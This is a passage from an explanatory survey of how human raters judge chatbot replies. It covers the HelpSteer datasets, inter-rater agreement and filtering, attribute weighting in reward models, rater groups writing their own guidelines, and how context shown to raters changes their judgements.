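| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Some of the improvement probably came from clearer guidance, but some must have come from selection. Suppose three raters give a reply 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and two more give it 1 and 4. The researchers would keep the closest three scores, 3, 4 and 4. The average rises from 2.4 to 3.7, and the reply passes the final filter easily, although two of the five raters thought it was close to useless. The final kappa of 0.79 measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept, so people who train new raters on the same guideline shouldn't expect to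 match it.

Coherence had the lowest agreement at the start, probably in part because of the kappa paradox, since the average reply scored 3.64 out of 4. The last filter was based only on helpfulness, which may be why it hardly affected agreement on complexity and verbosity.

### How far the parts predict the whole

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each attribute's score and the helpfulness score in both datasets:

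| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for $0.8525^2 = 72.7\%$ of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that all four attributes together account for 73.0%, so the other three add very little to a prediction based on correctness. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%.

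This doesn't establish that people care almost only about truth, because the correctness scale also covers whether the reply did what the user asked, which is most of what "helpful" means. The same person gave both scores, so their overall impression of the reply may have influenced each score. Factual errors had a much weaker effect in Hosking and colleagues' study, where different people gave the two judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94 because facts mattered more in HelpSteer2, where nearly all the replies were coherent. But HelpSteer2's scores are averages of three ratings, which may also have raised the correlation by removing some random error.

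The HelpSteer paper treats the low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness as a welcome sign that length hardly influenced raters. But the correlation would also be about zero if length decided every score, with half of the raters liking detail and the other half disliking it equally, because their preferences would cancel out. The same would happen if detail helped with some requests and hurt with others.

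### One overall score or a sum of parts

In another example from the HelpSteer2 guideline, the user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One reply is "No". The other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both score 4 for correctness and coherence. The first scores 0 for both verbosity and complexity, while the second scores 2 for verbosity and 1 for complexity. The model answer gives the first reply 4 for helpfulness and the second only 3, since the user wanted one word.

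If researchers computed helpfulness by averaging correctness and coherence, the two replies would tie. To separate them, the formula needs a penalty for length. Wang and colleagues used one when they tested a reward model that predicts all five scores:

$$\text{score} = 0.65H + 0.8C + 0.45K + 0.55X - 0.4V$$

Here $H$ is helpfulness, $C$ correctness, $K$ coherence, $X$ complexity and $V$ verbosity. The one-word reply scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. Without the helpfulness term, the one-word reply still scores higher, 5.0 to 4.75, so in this case the other attributes together rank the two replies in the same order as the rater.

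But the weights are the same for every request. Someone who asks for a thorough comparison of two mortgages probably wants detail, yet the formula would still subtract up to 1.6 points for it. A rater who gives an overall score can judge detail differently depending on the request. The formula also lets one quality make up for another. If the other scores stay the same, a reply gains 2.2 points by moving from basic to expert language, which is more than the 1.6 it loses by dropping from fully correct to half correct. In practice, helpfulness would usually fall too, which would reverse the result. Sun and colleagues' rule doesn't let one quality offset another, because a reply has to pass every dimension.

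The researchers, not the raters, set the weights. They searched for the values that worked best on RewardBench, a collection of paired replies in which one reply in each pair is marked as better. A different test could have produced a different weight for verbosity.

Giving attributes equal weight in an average is also a choice. In UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, GPT-4 scored replies for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness on a ten-point scale. Other researchers later averaged the four scores and treated the reply with the highest average as the winner. By that method, a reply with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 5 would beat one with 8, 8, 8 and 7, despite its lower score for truthfulness. Anyone who trained a model on the result would see only which reply won, not the separate scores.

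Keeping the attribute scores separate lets designers decide on the weights later and choose different ones for different products. They can also use the scores to control a chatbot's style. Using the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues trained a model that accepts a target for each attribute. Raising the verbosity target increased the average reply length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Separate scores may not be needed for picking the better reply, though. A later reward model trained on helpfulness scores alone got 93.0% on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes got 92.4%, a difference too small to mean much.

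### Comparisons with written reasons

That later result comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings. After scoring both replies on the five attributes, raters chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call a tie, though they could reject both replies as invalid. They also wrote a justification, typically of about 100 words.

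The guideline set out four priorities, in order:

1. Following the instructions in the request
2. Correctness
3. Formatting
4. Clarity, which includes avoiding unnecessary length

If the replies tied on everything else, raters were to prefer the shorter one. The necklace replies might not tie. Neither breaks an instruction or is clearly wrong, so a rater who thinks a numbered list is better formatting should choose the long reply before considering its length. In the guideline's photosynthesis example, the longer reply is rated slightly better because of its formatting and additional facts.

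When raters compared two replies with the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale can't record a small difference between two replies that both deserve a 3.

Agreement on the comparisons was 0.49 before filtering. Keeping only the three closest answers for each pair, and dropping pairs on which those answers still differed widely, raised it to 0.84 with no change in the guideline or the raters. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.88. This supports the suspicion that selection accounts for much of the improvement in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

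Wang and colleagues used a language model to check which attributes raters discussed in one justification for each pair. Of these justifications, 78% discussed helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Raters mentioned length this often even though verbosity scores had almost no correlation with helpfulness, which fits the idea that length sometimes made a response more helpful and sometimes less.

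Only 6% of the justifications mentioned style, such as whether a reply was friendly or funny. The researchers credit their guidance for keeping raters focused on substance. But the raters had just scored each reply on five named attributes, so they were likely to write about those attributes. As with the crowdworkers who had learned Sun and colleagues' definition, their responses are weak evidence of what people would mention unprompted.

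The reasons weren't much use for training. A model that learned to write a justification and then name the winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a similar model that learned only to name the winner. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed format. The reasons may still help people who want to understand a disagreement.

### HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed set of dimensions may not capture everything a rater has to say. For example, a low correctness score on a reply of several thousand words doesn't show where the mistake is. They instead asked raters to write 50 to 250 words of feedback, beginning by calling the reply not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. This kept the five-step helpfulness scale in words, but raters no longer scored the other four attributes.

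Other people then edited the replies to follow the feedback. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits tended to make replies shorter, and the researchers suspect this was because deleting text is easier than writing it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each with justifications of one or two sentences. The more than 6,400 raters came from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code, and those who judged other languages had to be fluent in them. They could search the internet but not use a chatbot. Agreement after filtering was about 0.90 for general requests, science and code, and 0.86 for other languages.

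Raters for the other languages were more likely to call a reply only slightly better. They worked for Translated, while Scale AI managed the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the requests in other languages were easier and produced more similar replies. If training explains the difference, the strength of a preference depends partly on who trained the rater.

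The new data did not solve the length problem that had motivated HelpSteer. The researchers trained one reward model on the general, science and code comparisons and tested it on pairs in which one reply was known to be better. It chose the better reply 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the worse one was longer. A model trained on the multilingual comparisons dropped less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

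### Why raters disagreed

The HelpSteer researchers generally treated strong disagreement as a sign that a rater had made a mistake or that the task was too subjective. Three of them also worked with Zhang and colleagues, whose study of diverging preferences gives more support to subjectivity than to rater error. That study used HelpSteer2, including the ratings NVIDIA had filtered out, and MultiPref, in which four raters compared each pair of responses.

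The researchers read 100 randomly chosen splits from each collection and developed a list of ten causes. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new splits from each to test whether they could apply the list consistently. A split could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | A user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply describes the server, and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
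| Verbosity | The two necklace replies | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A simpler or a more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to answer a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
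| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two wrong answers to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that personal preference influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, through factors such as verbosity, complexity and different readings of an underspecified request. The rates for safety and refusals differ so much because MultiPref includes requests that people wrote to provoke harmful replies, while NVIDIA tried to keep unsafe material out of HelpSteer2.

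The percentages are rough. With 50 to 100 examples from each collection, a figure of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 to 14 points. The three researchers also disagreed fairly often about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Since one split can have several causes, some of the splits counted in the figure of over 75% may also have involved a mistake.

More importantly, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies, without asking the raters. The raters may have disagreed over a sentence in the middle of a reply, even when a large difference in length seemed the obvious explanation. In HelpSteer2, the researchers also had to infer preferences by subtracting one helpfulness score from another. Raters' own written reasons, like those in HelpSteer2-Preference, would be more direct evidence, though people don't always know why they prefer something.

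### Keeping disagreement or averaging it away

An experiment in HelpSteer2-Preference provides the best evidence for removing disagreement. The best reward model before a final adjustment scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when the researchers put back the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and to 92.3% when they also used every rater's answer instead of the closest three. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues read some of the early feedback and found that a rater who disagreed with four others was usually mistaken.

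These are good reasons to remove mistakes, but RewardBench can't measure what is lost when researchers remove differences in taste. Every pair in it has one correct winner, so a model's score doesn't drop if it strongly favors the long necklace reply when raters are evenly split.

Zhang and colleagues tried to preserve the disagreement by training reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In one version, the score of reply A follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the gap between two replies is distributed as

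$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

where $\rho$ allows for the fact that people tend to give similar replies similar scores. A gap of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and a gap of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Suppose the average gap is 0.5 in favor of A. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.5, the model predicts that about 2% of raters strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If it is 2, the model predicts that 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B. A conventional reward model would give both pairs the same gap of 0.5.

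This version, which kept the disagreement, predicted which reply a rater would choose as accurately as conventional models did. It was only moderately good at spotting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one that wasn't, it would pick out the divisive one about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Conventional models did slightly worse than guessing.

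A designer who knows that a pair is divisive still has to decide what the chatbot should do, such as asking the user how much detail they want. But automated tests may discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score replies to ambiguous requests, those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9 out of 10, while those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5. The researchers recommend removing divisive requests from such tests or evaluating them separately. Their position partly overlaps with NVIDIA's, since both would sometimes leave divisive examples out.

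How to handle disagreement between raters could depend on the attribute. In Coyne's terms, a majority answer is defensible for facts, while a split over how much detail is helpful is evidence about what users want. HelpSteer2's separate scores would let researchers tell many of these cases apart, but its final filter removed replies based on disagreement about overall helpfulness, whatever the cause. NVIDIA has since released the individual ratings, including those it had excluded, so other researchers can handle disagreement differently.

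## Guidelines that groups of raters wrote for themselves

When HelpSteer2's raters disagreed, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guideline for them. Raters can also write the rules themselves, by comparing their answers and deciding how to treat each kind of case they disagree on. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of people do this separately to see whether the pairs would arrive at the same rules.

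The title refers to legal systems in which judges follow earlier decisions. When a court settles a case that no rule clearly covers, later courts treat the decision as precedent, so two countries can end up with different law on the same question. Similarly, raters who discuss their disagreements settle an awkward case and then treat similar cases the same way. After a few meetings, they have rules that nobody outside the group knows.

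### How the pairs worked

The raters were twelve researchers, all co-authors of the paper. They read short everyday conversations and judged possible next lines, most of them written by chatbots such as GPT-3 and some by people. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

- Appropriateness, or how well the reply suits the context
- Information content, or the amount of information it conveys
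- Humanlikeness, or how far a human could have produced it

Nobody scored helpfulness itself, but the first two qualities are close to "relevant" and "informative" in Sun and colleagues' definition. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the pairs little more than the one-line definitions of the qualities.

1. Each pair met for 30 minutes to agree on an approach.
2. Both members scored the same 50 replies alone, and then learned their kappa for each quality.
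3. They met again for 30 minutes on a recorded video call, compared answers and tried to settle the cases behind their disagreements.
4. If their average kappa was below 0.7, Groups 1 and 2 scored the same 50 replies again in a new order. Once they reached 0.7, they moved on to 50 new ones. Groups 3 to 6 moved on to new replies every time.
5. After two to five rounds, each member scored 400 more replies and wrote a guideline, which the pair then merged into one.

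Of the six groups, only Groups 1 and 2 reached an agreement score of 0.7. Lee and colleagues think that going back over the same replies helped the pairs refine their rules. Memory may also have helped, since two people who have just agreed that a reply deserves a 4 can both give it a 4 again without having a rule that works on other replies. When Groups 1 and 2 moved to new replies, their agreement fell, and it rose above 0.7 again only after they had discussed and rescored those replies.

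For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, twelve candidate annotators labelled 34 messages, then revised their labels after seeing a set of reference answers. Their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The researchers warn that the second figure measures how people respond to seeing the answers, not independent agreement.

### An invented example

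Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, and two groups of raters judge whether each of four replies is informative. In each group, the raters at first disagree about the reply "No."

Group A decides that "No" fully answers the user's question, so it makes it a rule that a reply is informative if it answers the question. Group B decides that a single word can't be informative, and requires at least two facts.

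| Reply | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | Informative | Not informative |
| "No, but it opens at ten on Tuesday." | Informative | Informative |
| "It has forty rooms and a Roman mosaic." | Not informative | Informative |
| "Museums are wonderful places." | Not informative | Not informative |

If everyone applies their own group's rule correctly, kappa within each group is 1. Between the groups, raters agree on two replies out of four. Both groups call half of the replies informative, so chance agreement is also 0.5, and kappa is

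$$\frac{0.5 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0$$

A chatbot trained on Group A's answers might learn to be brief, while one trained on Group B's might learn to add facts the user didn't ask for. Researchers who saw only one group's perfect score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Where the real groups diverged

The six pairs interpreted appropriateness in much the same way, although they worked separately. They all considered whether the reply made sense and was relevant to the conversation. Their rules for information content had much less in common:

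| Group | What earned a high score for information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Being specific to this conversation |
| 2 | Covering the question with valid information, in at least four sentences |
| 3 | Containing three or more distinct pieces of information |
| 4 | Making sense, fitting the conversation and adding something new |
| 5 | Giving reasons, for instance in several clauses |
| 6 | Being long and full of specifics |

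Groups 3 and 6 looked only at the reply and counted what was new in it, so a short, generic reply scored low. Groups 4 and 5 also considered the conversation, and gave at least a 3 to a relevant reply that added nothing new. In the fourth round, one Group 5 member's ratings for information agreed more with those of a Group 4 member (kappa 0.39) than with those of the four members of Groups 3 and 6 (kappa 0.01 to 0.09).

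The same groups also disagreed about humanlikeness. If a reply repeated an earlier line word for word, Groups 3 and 6 could still score it highly, because a person might well say that sentence. Groups 4 and 5 marked it down because a person wouldn't say it at that point in the dialogue.

These choices could reverse a comparison between chatbots. Under Group 4's rules, GPT-3 averaged 4.31 for information and one version of the chatbot Plato2 averaged 2.63. Under Group 6's rules, GPT-3 averaged 2.56 and the same version of Plato2 averaged 4.18. Both groups rated GPT-3 as more appropriate.

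Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use reliability as a stand-in for validity or reproducibility. Another team could start from the same definition, work just as carefully, and get different results.

All the groups received a definition based on the *amount* of information. Group 2 added correctness to it and Group 4 added relevance, so at least some of the guidelines measured something other than what the definition described. The groups' rules could still be valid for different uses, since the groups arguably had no shared purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot for customer service might have good reasons to prefer Group 4's rules, and someone building a reference tool might prefer Group 3's.

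According to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), there was no standard scheme for judging dialogue, and most large annotation projects defined their own. "Informativeness" scores from two papers may therefore measure different things.

### Giving the guidelines to crowdworkers

Lee and colleagues then gave each guideline to crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, who scored the same 400 replies. To qualify, crowdworkers had to reach an average kappa above 0.7 with the guideline's writers on a trial batch. Ten people tried for each of the first two groups, and three and four of them passed. Agreement among crowdworkers using the same guideline was still mostly low:

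| Quality | Group 1's guideline | Group 2's | Group 3's | Group 4's | Group 5's | Group 6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Information | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The crowdworkers had the written rules but hadn't heard the discussions that produced them. Raters in Groups 1 and 2 had agreed well with their own partners, so they had probably settled some points without writing them down. Some crowdworkers may also have passed the trial by luck.

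Group 4's guideline did best on two of the three qualities, perhaps because it linked the scores. A reply that made sense, fitted the conversation and added something new got a 5 for both appropriateness and information. Under this guideline, each chatbot's average scores on the three qualities were within about half a point of each other, while under Group 6's they differed by up to 2.4 points. Crowdworkers who make nearly the same judgement three times can be consistent, but researchers then learn little about each quality from the separate scores.

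Group 4 also accounts for most of the evidence that crowdworkers diverged on information. Across Groups 3 to 6, crowdworkers' average kappa was 0.31 within a guideline and 0.22 between guidelines. Without Group 4, the averages are 0.23 and 0.26, so crowdworkers agreed about as much with people using a different guideline as with people using the same one. The evidence that raters diverged on information therefore comes mainly from the researchers' own scores.

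### What discussion can settle

Discussing a definition can raise questions its writers hadn't considered, such as whether to judge a reply on its own or in context. If the two museum groups met, they would soon find that they disagree about "No." They might then replace "informative" with two dimensions, one for answering the question and one for the number of facts, which would be better than a compromise score that measured neither.

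It's harder to say how much discussion improves agreement. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students split French citizens' contributions to public consultations into separate arguments. A third of the way through, four of the five met to discuss cases they had handled differently. Their average disagreement about where to divide the texts fell from 0.10 to 0.08, on a measure where 0 means identical divisions. Part of this modest gain may have come from practice, since the study had no comparison group that continued without meeting.

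In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers tested their guideline on about 50 samples, answered questions, revised the rules, and then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the remaining disagreements came from borderline cases rather than an unclear guideline.

But complete disagreement is rare even by chance. If five people chose at random among five labels, they would all choose different labels less than 4% of the time. An unclear guideline may also split raters into two groups, as "informative" did in the museum example, and counting only five-way splits would leave out such cases.

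Members of a group may also agree because one of them is more senior or persistent. Lee and colleagues required pairs to record their meetings so that outsiders could examine how the pairs reached each rule. Researchers could also ask each person for their own criteria beforehand, as Sun and colleagues did, to keep a record of any views the group later overrules.

### A guideline that outsiders could apply

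Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, had much more success in passing their rules on to other people. They studied what they call goal displacement, in which a chatbot offers reassurance in place of the help a user asked for. Raters score each reply from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Scale | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Goal fidelity | Whether the reply advances what the user asked for |
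| Feasibility acknowledgment | Whether it deals with any hard fact that limits the user's options |
| Displacement severity | How far emotional support has replaced useful content |

In one worked example, someone with newly diagnosed diabetes is scared and doesn't know how to afford insulin without insurance. The reply sympathises at length and mentions that "there are programs out there". Raters judge displacement with a deletion test, in which they mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and consider what remains. Almost nothing remains here, so the reply gets 3 for displacement, the worst score. It gets only 1 for goal fidelity because it names no programme.

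The two authors scored 4,134 replies from 18 models themselves. Much like Lee and colleagues' pairs, they had developed some of their rules by discussing disagreements. In one early case, a reply gave medical advice that ignored a serious constraint. The author with clinical training gave it 0 for goal fidelity because following it could cause harm, and the other gave it 2 because it contained usable steps. They decided that such advice could score at most 1, but their published manual still allows a 2 or 3 for replies that ignore a constraint.

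To test whether outsiders could apply the scales, Ariel and Laban hired two raters through Prolific to score 191 of the replies. The raters received the manual's description of each score, four worked examples and a comprehension check. The expected time was six hours, or just under two minutes per reply. The table gives agreement as a weighted kappa:

| Whose scores | Goal fidelity | Feasibility | Displacement |
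|---|---|---|---|
| The two outside raters | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| The outside raters' average against the authors' average | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The two authors | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Outsiders don't always do this well. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers tested on 20 texts agreed with other human coders consistently less than those coders agreed with each other.

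Ariel and Laban's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, whose formula penalized small disagreements more heavily relative to large ones. Ariel and Laban chose a sample with roughly equal numbers of displaced and non-displaced replies, which avoids the kappa paradox. Agreement was weaker when users wanted only sympathy and the chatbot's likely failure was to give unwanted advice. In those cases, one outside rater's agreement with the authors on displacement had a kappa of 0.66.

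### Better definition or better training?

The high agreement could mean that the scales describe something most people can recognize, or that the examples taught the two raters to see replies as the authors do. Both raters received the definitions and the training together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. They scored replies that weren't in the examples, so they must have done more than memorize answers.

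The raters also judged, without using the scales, whether the chatbot had put being nice above being useful. They agreed on 172 of the 191 replies, a kappa of about 0.75. Ariel and Laban take the answers as evidence that ordinary readers notice displacement without the scales. But these raters had already studied the scales, so they may have been applying their training to a differently worded question.

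The raters' own views of helpfulness suggest that training mattered. They scored how helpful they found each reply from 0 to 3, and these scores correlated at only 0.42 with Ariel and Laban's scores for goal fidelity. When the same raters scored goal fidelity itself, each agreed with Ariel and Laban at a kappa of about 0.87. They had learned to apply the definition without adopting it as their own idea of a helpful reply. Part of the gap may come from inconsistent helpfulness scores, as Ariel and Laban don't report how well the two raters agreed on them.

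A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the definition is faulty. Ariel and Laban don't present goal fidelity as a measure of overall quality, and they accept that some users may prefer a gentler, less practical reply. Raters also record factual errors separately, so a confident but false answer can score well for goal fidelity even though a rater who spots the error has good reason to call it unhelpful.

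Researchers could separate the effects of definition and training by giving some raters a short definition and others the full description of each score, then showing worked examples to half of each group. If the full descriptions raised agreement even without examples, much of the improvement would be due to the wording. Researchers could also repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment by giving several teams only a one-sentence definition of goal displacement and comparing the manuals the teams write.

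## Experiments on what raters are shown and asked

Raters can apply a guideline correctly and still misjudge a reply if they aren't shown something they need. Suppose a chatbot recommends *Titanic* to someone who wants a love story. The recommendation looks good unless the rater can see the earlier message in which the user mentioned having watched it. Showing raters the whole conversation would prevent this mistake, but long conversations are slow and tiring to read, so many researchers show only an excerpt.

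Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how this shortcut affects the judgements. They used ReDial, a collection of conversations in which one person wants a film and another recommends one, and chose replies from 40 of them. (The "system" that raters judged was therefore a person.) Crowdworkers judged the same replies under six conditions:

| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
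|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages, treated as the full context | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first message stating what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A statement of the user's need, written by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| A summary of the conversation, written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Raters judged relevance by answering yes or no to whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. They judged usefulness by choosing between very, somewhat and not useful. Raters judging usefulness also saw the user's next message, because a film can match a request and still not appeal to the user. Three crowdworkers judged each reply on each question, for a total of 1,440 judgements. The 78 crowdworkers earned $0.40 per task, or about $14 an hour, so a typical task took less than two minutes.

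### Why full context helped with only one question

People in ReDial tend to say what they want early in the conversation. A rater who sees only the latest exchange may read a request for "another one like that" without knowing what "that" refers to. Earlier turns can supply this information, and raters agreed more on relevance each time they were shown more of the conversation.

Raters who saw no earlier messages also judged more replies relevant than raters who did. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suggest that raters judge a reply relevant when they see no reason not to. Researchers who test a chatbot on short excerpts may therefore overrate it.

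Raters agreed fairly well on usefulness even without earlier messages, since they could see the user's reaction in the next message. They agreed less when they had the full context, because it sometimes contradicted that reaction. In some conversations, the recommender suggested a film the user had already seen, and the user then said they would watch it. The user seemed satisfied to raters who saw only the last exchange, but those who saw the whole conversation had to decide whether the recommendation was useful because the user accepted it or useless because the user had already seen the film.

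The scale didn't help raters decide how to score a repeated film. To earn the top score, a reply had to meet the user's needs and also be comprehensive, accurate, diverse and personalised. A repeated film might meet those needs without adding diversity. The extra context may therefore have exposed a gap in the definition that raters with less context had no reason to notice.

With only 40 replies, each kappa has a margin of error of very roughly 0.15 to 0.2, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.56 could be chance. The researchers tested whether each kappa was better than chance agreement, but not whether the conditions differed. The result for relevance is more convincing because agreement rose steadily and the rise has a simple explanation.

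### The same agreement, different labels

Siro and colleagues also took the majority label for each reply and checked how often it was the same in two conditions:

| Conditions compared | Same relevance label | Same usefulness label |
|---|---|---|
| No context and three messages | 59% | 42% |
| Three messages and full context | 68% | 28% |
| No context and full context | 61% | 15% |

Raters with no context and raters with full context gave the same usefulness label to about six of the 40 replies. Choosing among the three labels at random would have produced about 13 matches. Kappa was at least 0.56 in both conditions, so the raters weren't answering at random, and the context must have changed their answers systematically.

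Kappa measures agreement among raters who saw the same screen, so agreement can be perfect within two groups that give opposite labels. For example, three raters who see a user accept a film may all call the recommendation very useful, while three others who also see that the user had watched it before may all call it not useful.

This makes it risky to compare a chatbot rated on excerpts in one study with a chatbot rated on whole conversations in another. Agreement also can't show which set of labels is right. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that, without ratings from the people who had the conversations, they can't say which amount of context is best.

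### Replacing the conversation with a short description

In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors write their own summary of what the user wants. Siro and colleagues instead gave raters a ready-made description to test whether it could replace reading the conversation.

The simplest method, which produced the highest agreement, was to search for phrases such as "looking for" and copy the user's first message that stated a preference. Raters who saw only this message agreed at least as well as those who saw the full context. The method probably worked because users in ReDial usually want the same thing throughout a conversation. It would work less well if a user asked for a comedy and then decided on a documentary.

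Usefulness labels from raters who saw the copied request matched labels from the other conditions less well than those from raters who saw a summary did. Siro and colleagues suspect that raters with the copied request sometimes agreed on the wrong label. This is plausible because none of them had seen the messages between that request and the current exchange. High agreement may again have made the labels look more accurate than they were.

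The researchers had to replace 15 GPT-4 summaries that left out more than a third of the films mentioned, and raters complained that summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but any summary leaves something out, and raters who all read the same summary will all miss the same information.

### Showing raters what the user said next

A companion study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), measured the effect of the user's next message by itself. Crowdworkers saw a request and a reply from one of 100 ReDial conversations, and some also saw what the user said next. They scored four qualities on a slider from 0 to 100, with three raters for each reply. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user was.

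| Quality | Median score, without → with next message | Kappa, without → with | Correlation with experts' satisfaction rating, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 → 65 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 → 56 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 → 50 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
| Quality of explanation | 25 → 22 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.42 |

The change in average score was statistically significant for usefulness and interestingness but not for the other two.

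Without the user's next message, raters scored usefulness much like relevance. They could see whether a film fitted the request but not whether the user had already watched it or disliked the lead actor. Once they could read the user's reaction, their usefulness scores fell and matched the experts' ratings better. It is unclear from the paper whether the experts also read the reaction. If they did, some of the improvement is simply due to both groups having the same information. Two questions can therefore seem redundant only because raters weren't shown the information they needed to answer them differently.

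The same message made relevance harder to judge. Some raters scored a film high because the user liked it, even though it didn't fit the request, or low because the user didn't like it, even though it did fit. Researchers who want both judgements could ask about relevance first and then show the next message. When raters judged interestingness, they were influenced by how well the film matched the request, so Siro and colleagues propose hiding the request for that question.

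They also argue that the user's next message settles disagreements about vague or complicated requests. Of the roughly 50 replies whose usefulness raters had disagreed about most, 22 moved to the group with less disagreement once raters saw the next message. That count isn't evidence of an effect, because about 25 would have moved by chance if the researchers split the replies in half by disagreement each time, as seems likely from the numbers. Their reading of the 22 cases is more informative. In some, the user's reaction showed which part of a long request mattered most, and in others it made up for raters not knowing the film.

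Raters didn't always use the reaction. Many said they relied on personal knowledge to judge usefulness, and some looked up reviews. One wrote that a film "seems to be liked by many so it is useful", although the question was about this particular user.

A user's reaction is also limited evidence. People may promise to watch a film out of politeness, or thank the chatbot for a false statement they believe. Reactions are most useful for showing what the user wanted. In the necklace example, raters could easily choose a reply if the user's next message was "I'm at the till, just pick one".

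### Rewording a question

Raters also need to understand the questions. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, encountered this problem while collecting human scores to train a model to grade chatbot replies. In each of two trials, 18 crowdworkers judged 40 replies to Twitter conversations.

In the first trial, agreement between raters on the question "How specific is the response to some context?" was low, with a kappa of only 0.12. Kappa was even lower, at 0.05, for a question about how much background knowledge the conversation required. Lowe and colleagues suspected that these terms and their descriptions were too hard to apply.

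For the second trial, they replaced the question about specificity with "How common is the response?", called the quality informativeness, and gave clearer descriptions and examples. Kappa rose to 0.31. They concluded that wording strongly affects agreement, although the examples may account for some of the gain.

The new question also measures something different. "I don't know" is common and unspecific, so it would be rated similarly on both questions. But "My goat plays chess", in reply to a question about dinner, is very uncommon and unrelated to the context, so it would be rated differently on each. Raters may have agreed more because the new question measures something easier to judge.

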